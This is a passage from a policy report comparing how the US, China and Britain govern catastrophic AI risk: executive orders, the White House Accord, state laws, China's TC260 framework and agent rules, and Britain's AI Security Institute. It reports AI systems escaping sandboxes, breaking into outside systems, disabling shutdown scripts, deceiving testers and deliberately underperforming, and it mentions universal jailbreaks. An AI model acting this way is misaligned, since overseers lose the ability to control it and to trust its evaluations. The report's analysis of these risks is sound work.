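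The order has no compute threshold. It covers models based on what they can do, so it could include a small but dangerous model and leave out a large harmless one. In that respect it improves on the Biden order. But the only ability it considers is hacking. A model that gave excellent advice on making a pathogen but was mediocre at cyberattacks would fall outside the scheme, as would one that often deceived its operators. The order does not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

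The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, makes the final decision on which models qualify, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as Ropes & Gray (2026) point out. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but it works in secret. Other parts of the order also emphasize security. They require agencies to strengthen their own computer systems, call for a new clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, and direct the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

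Developers can refuse to take part. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence, permit or clearance before release. According to Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, quoted in SecureWorld, a president can create only a voluntary scheme without Congress, because existing national security laws offer no obvious basis for making companies submit models. That may be true of access to the models themselves, but Biden had found a legal basis for requiring companies to report on their tests, and Trump did not try to use it.

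The public cannot tell how well the scheme works. The White House finished the testing framework by the beginning of August but still had not published it some weeks later, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or even say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process productive. His statement shows that at least one leading lab cooperated, but not what the government would do if it found a serious problem.

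### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence", and that the White House said the new term captured the technology's promise and potential.

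The companies promised four layers of protection. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* gives them as follows:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
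- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that managers act on them.

The first layer covers cyber, biological and chemical threats. It also covers the possibility of a model hacking or entering computer systems in ways nobody intended, which is broader than anything the June order covers.

The Accord provides no penalty if a company breaks its promises. Trump called it "morally binding", but no agency supervises it and it creates no legal duty. It does not define what makes an auditor independent, and each company can choose and pay its own. Companies can keep the audit reports secret. The board committee must see that managers fix problems, but the Accord does not require it to take any specific action after a serious finding, such as delaying a release.

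A company that ignored the Accord would therefore risk little beyond embarrassment and the president's displeasure, though ordinary law would still apply to any damage its models caused. For example, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in under a California computer fraud law. The claimants argue that OpenAI cannot use the agent having acted on its own as a defense.

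The original text had no deadlines, but the White House announced some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them in full. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Auditors have no deadline for finishing any work, so a company can meet the December requirement to hire one by signing a contract.

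The Accord resembles the voluntary promises that Biden obtained from leading companies in 2023. Outside auditing and board oversight could make it more useful, if the auditors get enough access. It may also be a step towards legislation, since the text says that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time".

### What Trump says about AI risk

Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about loss of control and called for slower development, and Altman and Musk supported the call. Trump responded by blaming "negative forces" for raising such concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. He still opposes federal legislation, as Duball reported the day after the Accord, and praises the industry's "self-policing".

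His main argument is that the United States must stay ahead of China. He also sees AI as a source of growth and stock market gains. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported in December that he still bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

After the signing, Trump told reporters that he expected people to use frontier models for good, and added that "when they're not, I believe we are going to nab them". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with wrongdoers. This approach addresses misuse, where there is someone to arrest, but not the risk that a model acts against the wishes of a law-abiding operator.

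### Has the administration's view of loss of control changed?

There is good evidence that the administration fears specific security threats but does not share the wider worry about loss of control. Lutnick limited CAISI's attention to demonstrable risks. The June order deals only with hacking and gives the main decision to an intelligence agency. The president dismisses the executives who warn about loss of control, even though they run the companies that build the models. On this view, Mythos changed the administration's estimate of one danger but not its general outlook.

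The evidence for a wider change comes from events since September. The Accord refers to alignment and to models that enter systems in unintended ways. On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting, the task force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), so officials had listed control separately from the threats they already recognised.

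The task force's charter also proposes studying whether labs should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards, according to media reports cited in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a requirement would go beyond self-policing. But the charter also calls for a study of the harm excessive regulation might do, and Sacks is an outside participant.

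The Accord's reference to alignment may reflect the concerns of the companies that also signed it more than Trump's, since several of their leaders had been warning about loss of control for weeks. The White House's own statement of 3 December is better evidence of the government's attitude. It described controls that monitor the alignment of models and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

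The two readings are easier to reconcile than they appear. To a security official, the Hugging Face break-in was also a cyberattack, so the administration could respond to it without changing its idea of what counts as a threat. The evidence suggests only that officials now accept that models may break into systems on their own, and have asked for advice on controlling them. Neither the June order nor the Accord shows that they expect a lasting or irreversible loss of control. Of the federal policies described here, only the Accord's general promise to monitor alignment would cover a model that deceived its developers without hacking anyone.

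The task force must report to Trump within 120 days, by early 2027. A recommendation for compulsory incident reports would be strong evidence of a wider change, because Trump has said he prefers to leave the industry alone. A report that dealt only with foreign hackers and terrorists would support the narrower reading.

### State laws

American labs already have legal duties concerning catastrophic risk, but under state rather than federal law. California's SB 53, the first of these state laws, was signed in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger may come from weapons, from a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI system commits without meaningful human oversight, or from a model that evades its developer's control, which the June order does not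 cover.

| Law | Main duties for large frontier developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a frontier safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours; pay fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
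| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 |

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for how it will test models for dangerous abilities and respond if it finds any. Under SB 53, each developer writes its own framework, so two companies could both comply while accepting very different levels of risk. The law mainly prevents companies from keeping their rules secret or ignoring them.

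Reportable incidents under the California and New York laws include cases where a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The federal government has no comparable rule.

The state laws are also weaker than some of their supporters wanted. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment found in July 2025 that, partly because of that dispute, later state bills relied more on transparency and less on making companies liable for harm. SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

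States have since begun to go beyond publication requirements. Illinois requires audits, which give outsiders a legal role in checking what companies do, and in October 2026 California adopted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's decisions about how to apply SB 53 will also matter elsewhere. The companies signing the Accord will probably also have to satisfy state rules, which states can enforce with fines.

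### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks. According to DLA Piper (2026), the draft would also have written CAISI into law. That would have made it harder for a future commerce secretary to close the centre or change its purpose.

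The draft's treatment of catastrophe was less controversial than its potential to override all three state laws for frontier developers. ArcaMax reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it because of the override. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that it would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed the override. The argument for a single federal law is that companies would face one set of rules instead of several, but a weak law could remove stronger protections that already exist.

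In July the two representatives turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It would require independent audits and transparency reports. The July version allowed the government to suspend a model's development or deployment, and would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported it. Trahan has since revised the bill so that it would not override stronger state laws.

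| Proposal | What it would do about catastrophic risk | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revised version) | Create a federal regulator and evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Not passed |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Require government approval before the release of an advanced model | Not passed |
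| SAFE AI Act | Place government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models, and allow limits on how fast abilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar) | Outlaw AI that surpasses humans and pause advanced development | Introduced in September 2026; not passed |

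Others have suggested narrower powers. In September a group of senators was discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Anthropic has privately circulated its own bill. It would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws.

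These proposals show that concern about loss of control is well established in Congress, and that some Republicans share it. They are weaker evidence of what Congress will do. By mid-September, 11 AI bills on various subjects had cleared House committees, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, said at the end of that month that technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was elusive.

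Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives their majorities as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans to pass one. Trump could then veto it, and if every member voted, an override would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Without that much Republican support, a binding federal law depends on Trump changing his mind.

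## How seriously does the Chinese government take catastrophic AI risk?

Since 2024, Chinese officials have spoken about the risk of losing control of AI more often and in more detail, and more senior officials have raised it. Most of what they have written about this risk is voluntary guidance. Binding rules deal mainly with political content and how people use AI products, and the government still encourages developers to publish the weights of their best models. In autumn 2026, officials were drafting mandatory rules for AI agents and export controls on frontier models.

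### What China's leaders have said

In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven most senior officials, warned the World Economic Forum in Davos about unrestrained global competition over AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). He was speaking to an international audience about rivalry between countries, so the speech is weak evidence about China's domestic policy.

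In April 2025 Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the group of about two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party. He asked for technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". At a January 2026 session on future technologies in general, he raised the danger of losing control, as Rebecca Arcesati notes in DigiChina's forum. Outsiders see only summaries of these sessions, and the Party chooses what goes into them. But Xi was speaking to the people who run the country, so these remarks are less likely than a speech at an international conference to be meant to impress foreigners.

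Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said that because AI was advancing so fast, it was necessary to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation that MIRI quotes. The English summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), omits that line but includes his demand that AI remain "always under human control". The ministry apparently did not think the more alarming phrase was the main news for foreign readers.

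Xi also asked his audience to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks". Chinese regulators use these terms to sort risks by where they begin. Inherent risks (*neisheng*, 内生) lie in the technology itself, such as unreliable models, poisoned training data or insecure chips. Secondary risks (*yansheng*, 衍生), which some translate as "derivative", are the wider effects on society and the environment. They include humanity losing control of AI, though a model ignoring a shutdown order is an inherent risk. A third category, application risks, covers people misusing a system or using it badly. Arcesati takes the word "inherent" as a hint that Xi may be worried about flaws in the design of models.

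Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, points out in the same forum that Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety until the end of a speech or mention it briefly in a list. In Shanghai, Xi made it the second of his four main points, and he had given it more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days earlier. But his first point was about innovation and included support for open-source AI, and in his second he also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a common Chinese complaint about American technology restrictions.

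Other officials became more specific after OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape isolated test environments and attack real systems. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure.

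Wang was describing loss of control, while Chen's warning about the two models fits a more traditional fear of foreign technology. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China said in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Chen's essay also touched on existential risk. Schaefer also read the essay as an indirect criticism of American labs for hypocrisy.

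### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

The standards committee TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The CAC guides this work, so the framework is better evidence of official thinking than a scientist's article or a company pledge.

| Version | What TC260 wrote about loss of control | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | Mainly goals and principles |
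| 2.0 (2025) | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle | Risk grading; technical advice for each stage of a system's life |
| 3.0 (2026) | AI is already showing signs of improving itself; some models have deceived testers or resisted shutdown | Separate sections on agents and robots; detailed guidance on managing agents |

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) describes the first version of the framework as more a "declaration" than a set of instructions. The second version went further on both risks and remedies. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats it as a roadmap for future standards and sees growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the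 risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that an expert commentary on the CAC's website later said the new principle was meant to protect human survival and development, and referred to AI "breaking loose".

By version 3.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2026), TC260 no longer treated the danger as purely hypothetical. The committee writes in the preface that AI is already beginning to accelerate its own development as models optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the technology will exceed human foresight and control.

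The section on inherent risks describes model misbehaviour that would be familiar to Western safety researchers. To complete a task, a model may take permissions and resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 cites reported cases in which some models changed or disabled a shutdown script to continue working, and others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse. It also cites models that broke out of isolation to improve their test results and then entered real outside systems. TC260 names no company, but the last case closely matches the break-in at Hugging Face. The committee concludes that such behaviour makes systems harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests less reliable.

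These passages partly answer Arcesati's doubt about whether China's leaders worry about models with unintended goals. The people who write China's AI standards clearly understand that worry and think it belongs in an official document. The passages do not show that Xi shares their view, though TC260 took several phrases from his July speech, including the demand that AI stay under human control.

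TC260 also warns that an agent given a legitimate task may decide on its own to carry out a cyberattack, and that in a severe case this could cause a large-scale incident without warning. President Trump's order of June 2026 does not mention agents that decide to attack.

The general principles are more cautiously worded. TC260 calls for active study of shared norms for dealing with "catastrophic risks", but this sets no limit or deadline for anyone. The same paragraph makes innovation the "first priority". TC260 wants regulators to tolerate mistakes in new applications by using supervised trials, but to act promptly on risks to national security or human survival.

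### Biological, chemical and nuclear misuse

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, warned in 2024 that AI could make it easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework covers all the catastrophic risks in the American debate, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews. Concordia AI reported in early September that the Cyberspace Administration of China had flagged AI's biological risks and loss of control.

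Attention to these weapons is uneven across the government. According to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the country's official white paper on arms control discussed the dangers of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, but not AI-assisted biological weapons, nuclear weapons or cyberattacks. The omission is notable because an arms control paper is an obvious place to discuss these threats.

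### How TC260 grades risk

In version 3.0, TC260 grades AI risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how capable it is. OhmyNews reports that there are five levels and that more detailed rules for each industry will follow. Two of the three criteria depend on use, so the scheme suits a medical or banking product better than a powerful new model that only its developer can access. Yet some of the worst behaviour TC260 describes occurred in testing, before any public release. American and European rules based on a compute threshold would cover such a model earlier.

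### Does the framework bind companies?

The framework is guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law, but it may still influence them. Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, said in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview with the state broadcaster, that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. A Chinese company that depends on the CAC's goodwill has a reason to follow the CAC's advice.

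Enforcement would also require better tests. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China urgently needed regular professional testing for poisoned training data and hidden weaknesses in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safeguards, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks. That would resemble the audits Illinois will require from 2028, but the government would have a larger role.

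### Rules for AI agents

AI agents are the area where Chinese officials have come closest to turning concern about loss of control into rules. In May 2026 the CAC, the state planning commission and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy on agents. CNA reported that developers must get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They must also tell users about decisions an agent makes by itself and leave the final say to the user.

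The policy lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data and software flaws. The term covers failures such as an agent deleting files or spending money against its user's wishes, which are more ordinary than the power-seeking AI in TC260's first framework. But developers need a reliable way to stop an agent in either case, so companies that learn to do this with today's products may be better prepared for more dangerous ones.

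China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, Concordia's chief executive, told CNA that it would be the first of its kind in the world. Mandatory standards have legal force in China, so this would be a much stronger commitment than the framework. Its content may draw on an appendix to version 3.0, which OhmyNews compares to a system for managing employees: each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves its riskiest actions, and the operator cancels its credentials when the agent is taken out of service. These measures would limit the damage from a misbehaving agent, but they would do less against a model that hid its abilities from testers, because the operator would not know to restrict it more tightly.

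Progress on general legislation has been slower. A 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI but created no binding duties for developers, according to AI Safety in China. TC260's September 2025 guidelines on responding to AI emergencies did not explicitly address frontier risks. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into a broader law, The Straits Times reported. He gave no sign that the law would centre on catastrophic risk.

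### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls. They would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other 17. A frontier model's weights, source code and some other core technology would need a licence if the model met any of these conditions:

- its training used at least 10^26 operations
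- it has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how a model responds
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

By 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Four models, including Kimi K3, had more than two trillion parameters. The compute threshold aligns the draft with California's law, but the other two conditions would cover more Chinese models.

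China's commerce ministry gave loss of control as one reason for its proposed bans on exporting some AI technologies. In a statement that ITHome reprinted as *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), a spokesperson said that China had to prevent technology from getting out of control or spreading improperly. The spokesperson warned that non-state groups might use AI to attack infrastructure, defence industries or government systems, and repeated Xi's phrase about keeping AI under human control. According to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the proposed bans cover AI with a high success rate at writing and running malicious code, escaping sandboxes or copying itself. The last two abilities would matter greatly in a loss-of-control incident.

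The licences for frontier models are harder to explain as a safety measure. ChinaTalk thinks they mainly protect intellectual property, while the controls on hacking tools are aimed at security. The exemptions support that reading. The ministry promised automatic licences, usually granted at once, for companies that want to release AI technology as open source. It would not control technology already in the public domain, or foreign customers' use of a model over the internet. If officials thought weights like Kimi K3's were too dangerous to spread, they probably wouldn't offer near-instant permission to publish them. An export control also wouldn't prevent a model from causing harm inside China.

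The draft was still open to change on 17 November, when the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal published *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). One part took effect immediately, requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies while the ministries finish the new list. Registration gives officials new information, but it is a much weaker power than licensing.

### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

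Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and presented it as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as the work of prominent AI experts who then faced substantial challenges at home. CnAISDA brings together existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, so China did not gain a new government testing agency like Britain's.

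The association's name includes development as well as safety, and its launch at a foreign summit fits the Carnegie Endowment's view that the government backed it mainly for international discussions. It gives Chinese scientists who worry about catastrophe a recognised place to meet foreign counterparts. CnAISDA is not equal to the British institute, but the state has allowed these scientists to represent China on the subject.

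### What the binding rules cover

Since August 2023, companies have had to register with the CAC before offering generative AI to the Chinese public. The CAC had registered 748 services by the end of 2025, according to Lawfare. Companies must run tests and submit the results, but Matt Sheehan says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that the overwhelming majority of their effort goes into political and social content. Lu describes China's requirements for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind many applications, as modest.

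The registration system nevertheless shows that the Chinese government can hold back AI products. In 2023 companies delayed new models for three to six months while the CAC finished its rules and worked through the first approvals. China could use the same system to require tests for dangerous abilities, but its regulators have so far concentrated on content, which suggests that content is a higher priority for them.

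### The CAICT ranking

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, gave one of the clearest official-sounding judgements of how much loss of control matters. According to AI Safety in China, the institute acknowledged the risk from artificial general intelligence but ranked it a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

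The preface to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) gives some of the reasoning behind this. It describes the spread of AI through society as a "flywheel" of development and says that growth will last only if safety is built in. On this view, safety is valuable because it supports adoption. Ranking risks by how soon they are likely to occur also differs from Representative Beyer's argument about small chances of extinction.

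*AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, translated with commentary by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in ChinAI, lists failures of "value alignment" among the unknown risks of fast-improving models. Its four authors come from CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. Ding noticed that CAICT's published safety tests had narrowed. In April 2024 they covered whether models sought power or had anti-human tendencies, but the update for early 2025 reported only hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. CAICT later tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for hacking, so it was still studying some severe risks.

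Its ranking came before Mythos, the July break-in and version 3.0 of the framework. Officials who accept TC260's account of models escaping from tests would find it harder to call the danger remote. CAICT is also an adviser whose opinion does not bind the CAC or the Politburo. The ranking is therefore poor evidence of what the leadership believed by the end of 2026, though it is good evidence that a calmer view was respectable inside the state around the start of that year.

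### Support for open-weight models

China's policy on open-weight models is probably the most important evidence that its government is not strongly concerned about catastrophe. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders find it hard to check their safety rules. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi encouraged open source. The following month, according to CNA, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got round a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. The October draft still promised to make open release easy.

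The economic reasons for this are strong. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, open release attracts investors, talent and international goodwill, and suits companies that lack the chips to serve many users themselves. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* notes that the policy also helps spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries. According to Schaefer, roughly 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face are built on Chinese ones.

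The government may still impose some restrictions. The Jamestown Foundation sees signs of a system with different rules for different levels of risk, and Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish. But the government has not yet publicly held back a strong Chinese model on safety grounds.

### The reaction to American calls for a slowdown

*China Daily*, a state newspaper, described Amodei, Altman and Musk's appeal for slower AI development as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The *Global Times*, a Party tabloid, called it a "Cold War playbook". On 14 September 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering". The next day, he said governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings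 Over Risks* (2026).

The two statements can be part of one position, though they sound contradictory. Schaefer argues that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that China's own progress is the problem. Even the *Global Times* argued that shutting China out would make loss of control more likely. A country several months behind would also have good reason to distrust a proposal that could preserve its rival's lead, whatever it thought about the danger.

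But China has not proposed a slowdown on terms it would prefer. Since early 2026 the government has pushed companies to adopt AI in every industry, and under its framework, control of AI systems should improve while their abilities continue to grow. This policy is reasonable if engineers can work out how to control the systems as they develop them, but otherwise it leaves China exposed to the same danger as the United States.

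### Worry, diplomacy or political control?

In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Sheehan cautiously supports the view that official worry is real and growing. He says that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda before Mythos, mainly because the technology had improved, but that officials were still undecided about it. If the worry is real, warnings should become more detailed, appear in documents for Chinese readers and eventually lead to rules that burden the industry. The framework and the May policy on agents bear out the first two predictions. The third is still unproven, because the agent standard is unfinished and the export draft exempts open release.

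Lu argues that China's leaders have more reason to show they share international concerns now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier and competing for foreign customers. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is more sceptical. He calls China's willingness to make and keep strong international commitments on AI safety "low" in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

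A government that mainly wanted influence abroad would issue its warnings at international events, create bodies to work with other countries and avoid burdensome duties at home. Xi's speech in Shanghai, at a conference where China launched its World AI Cooperation Organization, fits this pattern well, and so does CnAISDA. Version 3.0 came out shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, but the timing is weak evidence of a diplomatic motive because TC260 had also published the two earlier versions in September. A desire for influence explains less well the Politburo session in January and the detailed instructions for Chinese developers, which do little to gain support abroad.

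OhmyNews offers a third interpretation, that Americans fear AI will escape human control while China's government fears it will escape the order of state and society. The list of risks in version 3.0 gives this some support. It includes illegal information that threatens ideological security, and TC260 classes other countries' export controls as an inherent risk of AI because they can cut off China's supply of chips and software. The registration system's emphasis on political content and the October draft's coverage of translation systems for languages spoken in China also fit this interpretation.

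A concern for political control does not explain why TC260 would write about models that deliberately do badly on tests. That concern is also compatible with a fear of catastrophe, since a party that insists on controlling every powerful organisation in the country has an additional reason to dislike machines that ignore orders. The evidence fits a government that has all three motives and has begun to treat loss of control as a real problem, but has not yet accepted much economic cost to prevent it.

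A Chinese model with hacking abilities like those of Mythos would test this. According to ChinaTalk, a co-founder of Zhipu predicted one before the end of 2026, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, expected one in February 2027. Sheehan thinks Beijing could respond more smoothly than Washington did, because the CAC already has a registration system that it could extend from content to cyberattacks. If the CAC stopped a company from publishing the weights of such a model, it would be choosing safety over a policy that Xi has personally endorsed. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could cause that change, but expects that the government would then close off access, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic, and tell other countries little about what had happened.

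## Where do Britain, France and the smaller host countries stand?

Britain has what it calls the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research, but no law on frontier models. France does less testing of its own, but companies there must obey the EU's AI Act, including rules the French government opposed in 2023. By November 2026, the leaders of both countries were asking for international safeguards. The five smaller hosts range from South Korea, which has a binding law on powerful models, to Israel, which has relied on voluntary guidance.

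### What Britain's AI Security Institute does

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that until then only the companies developing new AI models had tested them for safety, and that this had to change. He counted losing control of AI completely among the most extreme risks. In a paper published that autumn, UK government analysts wrote that they could not rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, although many experts thought it highly unlikely.

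Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities, tries to break their safeguards and studies ways to make them safer. It tests for hacking, chemistry and biology abilities, which mainly pose misuse risks, and also for autonomy. The autonomy tests in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* cover self-copying, simplified AI research tasks and the more basic skills a model would need before it could do anything hazardous on its own.

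Testers also look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods for bypassing a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. The department stressed that the institute's report was not meant to recommend policy.

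Britain's AI Security Institute reports £66 million in annual funding and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing power, and leading developers let it examine models before release. Its US counterpart, CAISI, gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth as much, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain therefore spends far more on government testing than the United States, where most frontier models are developed.

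In February 2026 the AI Security Institute also announced grants to 60 outside research projects on alignment, with £27 million in total funding from the institute and its partners.

In autumn 2026 the government announced an extra £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Even spread over three years, that would raise its yearly budget by more than half. The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported. Few governments have funded such a unit, and the decision to do so is hard to explain unless ministers expect these incidents.

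A further £165 million for biosecurity is a less clear sign of concern about AI risk, because much of it will pay for using AI to detect biological threats. That would be worth doing even if AI did nothing to increase those threats.

### Why the institute changed its name

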